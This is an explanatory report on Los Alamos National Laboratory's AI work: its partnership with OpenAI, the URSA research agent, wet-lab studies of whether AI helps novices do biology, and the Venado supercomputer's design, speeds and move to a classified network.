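# Los Alamos National Laboratory's AI work, the Venado supercomputer and the OpenAI partnership

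## Los Alamos and its laboratory's AI work

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in the mountains of northern New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and still works mainly on nuclear weapons. Since 2024 it has also worked with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The two began with a test of whether the chatbot helps untrained people do laboratory biology. In 2025 the laboratory installed one of OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, which it then moved to a classified network.

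### The county and the laboratory

Los Alamos County is small and rich, and its economy depends on the laboratory. It has 19,444 residents and 10,900 daily commuters, according to *The Smart Choice for Business Growth & Expansion*, the county's brochure for investors. The brochure puts median household income at $143,188, while SimpleMaps' *Los Alamos County NM United States*, which draws on the 2024 American Community Survey, puts it at $147,139. The main outside account is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating published in April 2026 after visiting that January. He describes the county as the wealthiest in New Mexico, with more PhDs per capita than any other in the country.

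The laboratory paid $819 million in salaries to employees in the county in fiscal year 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026). That is about $42,000 per county resident, but less than half of the laboratory's $2.04 billion payroll, because more than 65% of employees live in other counties. The laboratory had 16,487 regular employees and 1,378 contractors that year, about 18,000 people in all. (The report gives the total as 17,925, but the two figures add up to 17,865.) A contractor, Triad National Security, runs the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

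Most of the laboratory's budget is for those weapons. Congress gave the laboratory $5.13 billion for fiscal 2026, of which $4.34 billion, or 85%, was for weapons activities, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $6.75 billion, with 89% for weapons, and proposed cutting science funding from $84.7 million to $43.0 million. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a watchdog group, puts the 2027 weapons share at 86% because it adds an estimated $225 million of work for other agencies to the total budget.

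### Weapons without tests

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, when it set off the last one underground. While testing went on, a physicist who doubted whether an altered weapon would work could test one. Since 1992 the laboratory has had to infer the answer from simulations, laboratory experiments and old test data. This work of keeping nuclear weapons reliable without explosive tests is called stockpile stewardship.

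The three parts depend on each other. Computer models simulate the explosion, but they need measurements of how real materials behave. *What and Why* (Dickman, 2025) explains that the laboratory gets these from its proton accelerator, the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center (LANSCE), and from a second facility for radiographic experiments. Records of the old tests supply evidence from actual detonations. Physicists can use the models to study how a weapon would behave with a particular fault. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox that they can take a weapon and "give it the disease that we want", then blow it up on the computer in a thousand ways. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, recalled that computing in the 1980s was too primitive to replace new test data. Ending the tests therefore gave the laboratory a permanent need for the largest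 computers available. It also makes AI harder to use there, because nobody can check a model's answer about a weapon by detonating one.

Los Alamos was buying the newest machines long before the test ban. In 1943 the physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman gave the same problem to a team of people with desk calculators and to a set of IBM punched-card machines. The people kept pace for two days, then tired and fell behind. Los Alamos scientists later used ENIAC, an early digital computer, to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The laboratory got its own computer, MANIAC, in the early 1950s, and in 1976 it got the Cray-1, then the fastest computer in the world.

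### Who runs the AI work

Los Alamos National Laboratory is buying AI from an industry that is ahead of it in the field. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox that "for the very first time" on a really big scale, it was not in a leadership role. The laboratory was in this position when it announced its agreement with OpenAI in January 2025.

The agreement concerned a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers, such as OpenAI's o1 or o3. Most customers use such a model over the internet, on the company's computers. A weapons laboratory can't do that with secret data, which it keeps on a classified network that is cut off from the internet and used by cleared staff. The model had to run on that network, so OpenAI had to hand over the model weights, the file of learned numbers that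 makes up a trained model. Whoever has this file can run the model on their own computers.

The National Security AI Office builds the laboratory's partnerships with technology companies and universities. Jason Pruet was its director in January 2025. By January 2026 Mike Lang was director, with Geoff Fairchild as deputy director and the statistician Earl Lawrence as chief scientist. Lawrence also leads ArtIMis (Artificial Intelligence for Mission), a project of more than 100 people that develops AI models for scientific problems. The laboratory mentioned its AI Risks Technical Assessment Group in public statements in 2024, the year its work with OpenAI on biology began. In February 2026 the laboratory opened a shared workspace for researchers and AI specialists, which it describes in *How the Artificial Intelligence Technology Lab at Los Alamos will spark innovation* (2026).

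Los Alamos National Laboratory's website now presents much of its AI work as "superintelligence", and its main AI page is titled *Super Intelligence*. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. The laboratory's page applies the term to ordinary machine learning, although researchers usually reserve it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The laboratory has not announced such a system.

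### What the AI does

URSA, a research agent from the ArtIMis team, is the project with the clearest measurements. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it write files, run programs, read the results and choose a next step. *URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) describes several agents that researchers can combine. The planning agent breaks a problem into steps and revises the plan until it passes a check by a reviewing prompt. The execution agent writes and runs the code. The "hypothesizer" handles open-ended problems through a staged debate. The model proposes a solution under one prompt, identifies its flaws under a second, and suggests a rival approach under a third. It then returns to the first prompt to revise the solution in light of both.

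The team tried this on a problem from inertial confinement fusion, in which researchers compress a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The capsule had five layers, with aluminium on the outside and the fuel at the centre. URSA had to find a design that would release as many neutrons as possible in Helios, a program that simulates the implosion in one dimension. It started from a written brief that pointed to published design principles. The hypothesizer, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, produced a first design. The execution agent, running on o1, simulated it, and the researchers then prompted ten times for a design with a higher yield.

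The first design yielded nothing. In fewer than ten simulations, though, URSA had found near-optimal designs, above the target of 10<sup>17</sup> neutrons. The team compared this with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Starting from 10 trial designs, the best of four Bayesian runs needed 47 simulations to reach a comparable yield. Starting from 50, the method needed 65. (The paper describes that second case as 50 starting runs and 18 more, which would make 68.)

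A saving of that size would matter because more detailed simulations can take hours or days on the largest supercomputers. But the test was small. It compared three URSA runs with five Bayesian ones on a single problem, using simulated yields. URSA also started with the design literature and whatever o1 had learned about fusion in training, while the Bayesian method started with a scatter of trial points. Grosskopf and colleagues suggest that the language model's reasoning improved the search. It may have, but some of the gap surely comes from the model's prior knowledge.

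If URSA's advantage comes largely from reading, it should shrink in weapons work, where the useful literature is secret and o1 has presumably never seen it, unless the model can read the classified files. This is one reason to want a model on a classified network. Fusion capsules are also related to weapons work, since the Department of Energy pays for inertial confinement fusion out of its weapons budget.

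A second project deals with the proton accelerator, which operators have to keep adjusting because a drifting beam loses particles and wastes experiment time. In *Can AI Keep Accelerators in Line?*, McDonald (2025) describes an accelerator breakdown at another laboratory that the crew could not fix until they telephoned a former operator. By the laboratory's description, the Los Alamos beam is a millimetre wide and travels at what works out to about 84% of the speed of light. A full description of the beam has six dimensions, three for the particles' positions and three for their momenta, and instruments capture only part of that at once.

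The physicist Alexander Scheinker and his team use diffusion models, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to predict the rest. In training, the researchers add noise to an image until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. It can then generate a picture of the beam at a given moment, and the team wants to use such pictures to suggest adjustments for the operators to make. Scheinker's group has published the method in *Scientific Reports*, but the laboratory describes the version for its own accelerator as still in development. Keating also met chemists there who use AI to design targeted radiation therapies for cancer, but he reports no results from that work.

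### The Genesis Mission

Much of this work now comes under the Genesis Mission, a national programme led by the Department of Energy that Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It aims to build a shared platform of AI models, supercomputers and scientific data, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order compares the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that by July 2026 the White House was citing more than $5 billion in federal commitments.

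On July 22, 2026, the department named the first 278 projects. Universities lead 168, national laboratories lead 87, and companies and nonprofits lead the rest. Los Alamos leads seven and participates in 19 others. New Mexico's two weapons laboratories lead 13 in total, including six led by Sandia National Laboratories, which announced them separately in *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*.

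The list in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026) is a mixed one:

- an automated system for qualifying nuclear fuel
- a way to train models to turn scientific problems into code
- a model of how fractures develop in the Earth's upper crust
- predictions of how long structural materials will last in a fusion reactor
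- a tool for getting more energy out of underground reservoirs
- a system of AI agents for "deep co-design"
- better water forecasts from models of ocean and ice

The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) states that selection only opens negotiations and that the department can still withdraw, so "funding awarded" was premature. These are also first-phase awards, meant to test whether an approach works.

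None of the seven project titles mentions nuclear weapons. But according to *Genesis is sold as AI for science* (Scoles, 2026), seven of the 26 challenges that the department first set for Genesis concern nuclear weapons and national security. That work includes using AI to search the department's archive of weapons tests and classified experiments as part of stockpile stewardship. Separately, the weapons volume of the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI". The seven projects are therefore a poor guide to how much of the laboratory's AI work is military, since an open competition is unlikely to include secret work.

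### How staff and critics see the risk

Keating found people at Los Alamos rather calm about AI, having expected strong feelings at the place that built the bomb. Fairchild told Vox that he has no "p(doom)", Silicon Valley's shorthand for the probability that AI will lead to a global catastrophe, and doubted that most of his colleagues had one. "We don't talk about it," he said. Webster complained that outsiders "think we're building Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Scheinker described AI as "just more math". Lawrence worried that AI is taking over the grunt work through which young scientists learn their craft, and that the laboratory will have to train them some other way.

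Pruet spoke differently about AI while he was director of the National Security AI Office. He told the laboratory's magazine that many thoughtful people see enormous risks for humanity in AI, and that new international agreements may be the only way to manage them. He also said that AI was ceasing to be just a tool, which is nearly the opposite of Scheinker's view (Dickman, 2025, *Q&A with Jason Pruet*). Interviews with a few senior people can't represent the views of 18,000 staff, but Pruet's remarks show that Fairchild's "we" did not cover the whole office.

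Both directors had doubts about treating AI as an arms race. Pruet was "increasingly uncomfortable" with the idea, although he also thought AI could give a country a decisive advantage. Lang told Keating that it was a mistake to treat AI as a weapon or its development as a race against China. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where both worked, however, writes on its AI page that "we're in a pivotal race to gain advantage."

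Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors and criticizes Lawrence Livermore, the sister laboratory in California, argues that most of Livermore's AI work must be for weapons because about 89% of the lab's requested 2027 budget is for nuclear weapons. The same reasoning would apply to Los Alamos, where the share is also 89%. The figure is suggestive, but a share of the budget is not a share of the AI projects, and much of the weapons money goes to buildings, guards and plutonium.

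Herbert Lin, who studies international security at Stanford, is much less alarmed. He told Scoles that AI is "just another way of doing computers", and that nobody in the military or the government proposes to let it decide whether to launch. He says the possible uses range from correcting the grammar of a policy memo to controlling the launch itself, and the plans for Genesis fall somewhere in between.

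Lin is probably right about launches, but his answer doesn't address Tri-Valley CAREs' complaint that Livermore's supercomputers already help to develop new nuclear weapons without test explosions, and that better AI could make this easier. Lang's hopes for the secret data at Los Alamos support that concern. He spoke to Keating about a new high explosive that would not go off if dropped, and components that would be cheaper and safer to manufacture. These may be improvements, but they would change a weapon's design, which goes beyond keeping old weapons in working order.

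## The test of whether ChatGPT helps novices in a biology laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory's first joint project with OpenAI was an attempt to measure uplift, which is how much an AI model improves what a person can do. The worry was that a chatbot that helps a student make insulin in bacteria might also help somebody else make a weapon. Most earlier studies of uplift in biology had people write plans or answer questions. The laboratory wanted to watch people work in a wet lab, where they handle real liquids, cells and samples.

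A novice can learn from a textbook that a cell culture has to stay sterile and still contaminate it, because keeping it sterile takes practical skill. Biologists call this skill tacit knowledge, and people usually pick it up over years of practice. Biosecurity specialists often cite the need for it as a reason why information alone won't enable an amateur to make a weapon. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic lab skills. Either way, it matters whether a chatbot can teach some of these skills.

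### The plan of July 2024

OpenAI had already run a large written test, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students each answered five research questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Graders marked the answers for accuracy out of ten. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI pointed out that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and that its test had not covered the physical work.

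On July 10, 2024, OpenAI and the laboratory announced a study that would give GPT-4o to both experts and novices and measure how much it improved their laboratory work (OpenAI, 2024). GPT-4o could take in speech and images as well as text, so a novice could point a camera at the equipment and ask what to do next, without describing it in writing. The tasks, such as putting foreign DNA into an organism, keeping cells alive or separating them in a centrifuge, would be harmless stand-ins for more dangerous ones.

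Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced the same study that day but mentioned only experts as participants, which was odd because it gave the danger from non-experts as a reason for the work. The laboratory's AI Risks Technical Assessment Group was to lead its part of the study. Both partners linked the study to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models and protecting against them.

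### What the laboratory ran

The published study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was smaller than planned. It randomly assigned ten laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience to two groups of five. One group had only the internet. The other also had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the researchers encouraged this group to use "deep research", a mode for longer searches. Experts took part only as helpers, and the study dropped the planned use of voice and camera.

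The team dropped voice and video after volunteers found them distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Some disliked the model's voice or how often it interrupted them with questions, and others struggled to position the camera. The model also kept generating instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, which the researchers named the "red-button problem". A University of Virginia scientist, commenting in *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), pointed out that a wrong instruction given confidently can waste hours of lab work and lead a novice to improvise unsafely. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the red-button problem, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

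The task took three days and used *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. Participants had to put a ring of DNA into the bacteria, grow the ones that took it up, get them to produce proinsulin (the precursor of insulin) and collect the cells. The laboratory's scientists then looked for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. Participants worked separately, with an observer present, and had two attempts. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, for example by helping to word another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt.

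| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 plus internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Most of the failures came on day two, when participants had to grow the altered bacteria and start protein production. Of those who reached that day on their first attempt, three of four internet users and two of five ChatGPT users failed. Everybody who got past it completed day three, but in each group one person who completed all three days made no detectable proinsulin.

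In the text, Romero-Severson and colleagues mistakenly count one additional success among the internet users' second attempts. Their table of individual results shows two, which is the number needed to reach their total of three out of five. The table also has no day-one entry for two of the internet users' second attempts. Those two users apparently continued with bacteria from their first attempt, and one succeeded. Both ChatGPT users who tried again started over.

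### What ten people can show

Chance could easily have produced the first-attempt result of three successes in the ChatGPT group and one in the internet group. If ChatGPT made no difference, and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group in 55 of 210 equally likely cases, or 26% of the time. This calculation, called Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of 0.26, or 0.52 if an equally large gap in favour of the internet group also counts. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05. With one success among the internet users, all five ChatGPT users would have had to succeed to reach that.

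The other two rows of the table provide even weaker evidence, with one-sided p-values of 0.5. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, as on the first attempt, a study would need about 23 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If the rates were 60% and 80%, as after two attempts, it would need about 80 in each group.

Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that their pilot was too small for statistical significance. They also argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and the outcome is too hard to measure. They also do not think regulators currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather record in detail what mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the model, and treat those observations as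 a main result alongside the success rates.

This approach is sensible for finding out how a model helps or hinders people, because observers can see problems such as a machine having no red button without a control group. But differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants rather than stop testing. In a group of five, one unusually handy person moves the success rate by 20 percentage points, and we can't learn from observation alone how that person would have done without ChatGPT. Companies also do have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model or switch on a safeguard.

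OpenAI made a better argument against the usual significance tests in its 2024 study. It argued that they mainly limit false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do far more harm. That could justify acting on weaker evidence, but the pilot's first-attempt result would not be significant even at a threshold of 0.2, four times the usual 0.05.

The team's advice on sample size is also doubtful. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the number of people using AI should be about the inverse of the chance that a malicious user gives up after a failure. For a very determined user with a 1% chance of giving up, the rule gives a group of 100, which they reason would detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But if each person has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is only 63%. Even if someone did succeed, the team would still need a comparison group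 to show whether the model was responsible.

Their advice on choosing a task is more useful. The task should be safe, resemble what a real attacker might do, and have results that don't depend on an observer's opinion. It should be split into separate segments, so that someone who fails one can still try the next. In the pilot, a failure ended the attempt, so only four people reached day three the first time. Almost nobody should be able to complete the task without AI, because a control group that mostly succeeds leaves little room for improvement. Their own task was too easy by that standard, although the experts' help makes it hard to know how easy. If no perfect task can be found, they suggest setting a time limit, leaving out some supplies or mislabelling samples.

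They also see a possible safeguard in having a model refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory instruments, since people had trouble with the equipment. This would inconvenience many students, and the people it was meant to stop could look for instructional videos instead.

The laboratory had described the results more boldly in a July newsletter item, five months before the paper appeared. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", without mentioning the number of participants or the control group. The paper says the results are "consistent with" uplift and that measuring it would take more people. "Show ways" could refer to how uplift happens rather than how much there was, but few newsletter readers would read it that way. The item also described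 nonexperts learning to "produce and purify insulin", whereas the task in the paper was to produce proinsulin and collect the cells, with no purification.

### The larger trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much bigger experiment, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants came for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They got safety training and a short course on using AI models, but nobody taught them any biology or told them which materials to use. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which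 group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet only | AI models plus internet |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
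| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The last row was the main measure, and it shows no advantage for AI, with five successes in one group and four in the other. The AI group did better in most of the other rows. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. AI therefore seems likely to give a modest benefit and unlikely to give a very large one, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

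This trial had the opposite problem to the Los Alamos pilot, where the internet users did rather well. Here almost everybody failed the full sequence. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that the control group can rarely complete, but this trial shows that the people with AI also need to be able to complete it reasonably often.

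Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and the look of healthy cells, that people normally learn from a mentor. More than half of the participants with only the internet completed it, which supports Jia and colleagues' view that inexperience is a weak defence. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

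### Why the computer tests look so different

AI helps novices far more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI models, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports a 4.16-fold difference in accuracy, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, the novices with AI beat the experts.

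The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, which a model can supply more or less directly, and the models often scored higher alone than with a novice in charge. In the wet lab, a person has to ask the right question, notice when the reply is wrong and do the work by hand. People there also had weeks to search the internet and try again, which gave those without AI a chance to catch up. Consistent with this explanation, Zhang and colleagues found that AI gave no advantage on a virology problem where everyone received the key scientific paper at the start.

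Poor handwork, however, explains only part of the gap. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks of Hong and colleagues' AI group in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong materials, and then used those. By the new count, only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, so the handwork was less of an obstacle than it had seemed.

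Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to bad advice from the models, but acknowledge that nobody can know whether the other participants would have failed at the bench anyway. Participants who used the internet without a model did about as well on the same task, so it was evidently hard to plan either way. More importantly, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If bad advice was holding people back, a repeat of the trial with these models could find more uplift.

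The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using the internet. The institute tested some of the AI-written procedures in a wet lab, but the 4.7 figure is only for writing them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also quotes the institute as finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to AI models. That is a stronger claim, but it can't be compared with the two trials without success rates for people who lacked the models.

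The models in both trials are now well behind the best available, so the results are weak evidence of what a novice could do today. Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. OpenAI's latest work in the area, *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* from November 2026, tests how well AI agents interpret experimental data in 100 routine tasks and doesn't involve novices doing lab work.

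Finding people who can run another trial is probably harder than paying for it. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that helped with the 153-person study, put the study's cost at $1.9 million, comparable to that of some leading biology question sets. The study took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while participants were still in the lab. METR proposed running a trial about every six months to check the results of cheaper tests. On that schedule, two more trials would have been due by December 2026.

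## The Venado supercomputer and its successors

The biology volunteers used ChatGPT on OpenAI's computers. To run such a model on secret data, the laboratory needed a large enough computer of its own. In 2024 it had just acquired Venado, which was named after a peak in northern New Mexico and built for scientific simulation as well as AI. Researchers used it for unclassified science for about a year before the laboratory moved it to a classified network.

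### How Venado is built

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado around 2,560 Grace Hopper Superchips from NVIDIA, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Each superchip combines a conventional processor, Grace, and an AI accelerator, Hopper, in one package. The processor has 72 cores, each able to run its own instructions, so it handles varied tasks well. The accelerator does the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once.

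Venado also has 920 Grace CPU Superchips, each with 144 processor cores and no accelerator. These 132,480 cores suit older programs that have not been rewritten for accelerators. The system is an HPE Cray EX, the same family as the largest American supercomputers, and liquid piped to the chips cools them.

The main benefit of joining the two chips is faster memory access. An accelerator usually sits on a separate card with its own memory and receives data through a comparatively slow connection. In a Grace Hopper, the two chips can read each other's memory directly over a link that NVIDIA rates at 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times the usual speed.

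Simulations benefit because they do relatively little arithmetic on a lot of data. A program that models an explosion divides the material into a huge number of small cells and stores the pressure, temperature and velocity in each. At every time step it reads, updates and stores these values again, and the chip is often idle until the next batch arrives. Language models have a similar problem. To produce each word or piece of a word, the computer has to read a large part of the model's weights, which may not fit in one accelerator's own memory.

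Los Alamos had wanted chips like this for some time. NNSA (2026) reports that Galen Shipman, who designs the laboratory's advanced systems, lists high memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data) among the "unmet needs" that the laboratory and NVIDIA worked on together. BestHub's *Venado Supercomputer*, an unsigned history, credits the laboratory with persuading NVIDIA to develop the Grace processor, though that may overstate a single customer's influence.

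### Ten exaflops or a tenth of one

Descriptions of Venado give speeds that differ by a factor of about 100. One figure is 10 exaflops, or 10 billion billion arithmetic operations a second. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists Venado at 98.51 petaflops, or about 0.1 exaflops.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different kinds of arithmetic. Ten exaflops divided among 2,560 superchips is about 3.9 petaflops each, almost exactly NVIDIA's rating for a Hopper accelerator working with 8-bit numbers, which can take at most 256 different values. The rating also assumes that half the numbers are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. Without that assumption, the total falls to about 5 exaflops.

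The TOP500 list ranks computers by their speed in double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. Its test, Linpack, times a computer as it solves a large set of simultaneous equations, about 6.8 million in Venado's case.

The laboratory seems to have run the test on only part of the machine. TOP500 lists Venado with 481,440 cores and normally counts 204 per Grace Hopper superchip (72 processor cores plus 132 units in the accelerator). This implies that the test used 2,360 superchips, 200 fewer than the full set. On that count, the speeds per superchip are as follows.

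| Speed | Whole machine | Each superchip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speed | about 10 exaflops | 3.9 petaflops | theoretical, 8-bit |
| Double-precision peak | 130.44 petaflops | 0.055 petaflops | theoretical, 64-bit |
| Linpack score | 98.51 petaflops | 0.042 petaflops | measured, 64-bit |

Four factors account for the hundredfold gap. Skipping zeros doubles the AI figure. The shorter numbers make the arithmetic about 35 times as fast. The AI figure is a theoretical maximum, and the maximum in double precision is about 1.3 times what Venado achieved in the test. The missing superchips add a factor of about 1.1. The product of these factors is roughly 100.

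Storing the equations takes about 365 terabytes, or about 155 gigabytes for each superchip in the test. The Hopper accelerator sold when Venado was built has 96 gigabytes of its own, so the rest must have been in the processor's memory, which the accelerator shares.

For a weapons simulation, the double-precision figure usually matters most, because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. Suppose a computer keeps only five digits and has to add 0.001 to 1,000 a million times. The right answer is 2,000, but the computer rounds 1,000.001 back to 1,000 every time, so it ends with 1,000. A language model works with much less precise arithmetic, since each output depends on very many weights and a small error in any one of them rarely changes the next word.

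TechSpot's *Los Alamos' Nvidia-powered Venado supercomputer trades accuracy for efficiency* is right about the 10-exaflop figure. Its title could mislead, though, because Venado's chips can do both precise arithmetic for simulations and less precise arithmetic for language models.

Neither speed is a good guide to how fast a real program will run, since both apply only when the chip rarely has to wait for data. A second test, HPCG, fetches much more from memory and is closer to many simulations. LineShine in Shenzhen, which leads both rankings, reaches 22 petaflops on HPCG, or 1% of the 2,198 it reaches on Linpack (TOP500, 2026).

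### A falling rank

Venado entered the TOP500 list in 11th place in June 2024. It was 13th that November and 19th in June 2025, the rank the laboratory cited two months later when it announced the installation of o3. By early 2026 it was 22nd, and Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) put it 26th in the June 2026 list.

Venado fell in the rankings because other computers overtook it; its score is the same in every list. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux, a new system from the chipmaker AMD and the Department of Energy, entered the November 2026 list at 14th. That probably moved Venado down again, to 27th or lower unless a machine above it dropped out. It is unlikely to have fallen far, since only 27 systems on the list were new, the fewest ever.

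The rank is a poor guide to Venado's value for AI, because the list does not measure low-precision speed and many owners of large AI clusters never submit a score. It does show that Venado is not the government's main machine for simulating weapons, since El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, is about 18 times as fast on the same test. In 2025, Venado had many chips suited to language models, and the laboratory was ready to put them on a classified network.

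### The open year and the move

In its first year, researchers used Venado for unclassified problems. Los Alamos National Laboratory says they made "remarkable scientific breakthroughs" in materials science and design, DNA and the treatment of disease, and the resilience of the energy grid, but its announcement includes no specific results or figures.

The laboratory then moved the machine to a classified network. Its release of August 28, 2025 dates the move only to "earlier this year", while Vox puts it in August. According to the release, "the plan was always to move the machine". Researchers at all three NNSA laboratories now use Venado to study subjects that include how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats.

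Venado's move to the classified network ended its use for open research. University partners and foreign collaborators without security clearances lost access, and projects that still needed the machine had to find another computer or stop. Publication also becomes harder, because someone must review any result before it leaves a classified system. This could affect the biological work in particular. The laboratory published its small trial with novices in enough detail for outsiders to find mistakes, but they may not be able to check studies done on Venado in the same way.

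In the same release, the laboratory promised open researchers a replacement, saying it planned to install another AI machine in 2026, "dedicated to basic scientific research".

### Mission and Vision

That replacement is now behind schedule. In July 2026 NNSA said it expected to fully deploy two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, in 2027 and 2028. Mission is for classified weapons work and will succeed Crossroads, a 2023 machine with conventional processors. Vision is for open science and is presumably the system the laboratory had expected in 2026.

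If so, open researchers won't have the full machine until at least 2027, well over a year after they lost access to Venado. NNSA did not say which of the two systems would come first. The date is for full deployment, so some people may get access to part of a system earlier.

The Department of Energy first announced the pair in October 2025, according to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026). HPE will build both on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, the successor to the line that includes Grace Hopper. Vera is the processor and Rubin is the accelerator. NNSA wants the machines to run both simulations and AI agents.

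NVIDIA presents Vera Rubin as good at both simulation and AI. *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (Davison, 2026) repeats the company's emphasis on "native" double precision, meaning that the chip has circuits for 64-bit arithmetic and doesn't have to emulate it with many lower-precision operations. A weapons laboratory has reason to insist on these circuits because its simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, whereas most of NVIDIA's customers want AI, and a designer can please them by giving more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic and less to 64-bit.

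NNSA expected one server with the new processor to arrive at Los Alamos in the summer of 2026 for testing before the new supercomputers launch. In July, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Лаборатория Лос-Аламоса начала испытания чипов от Nvidia перед запуском новых суперкомпьютеров*, published on a Russian technology site, that tests had begun and that the new machines should have three times the processor performance of Crossroads.

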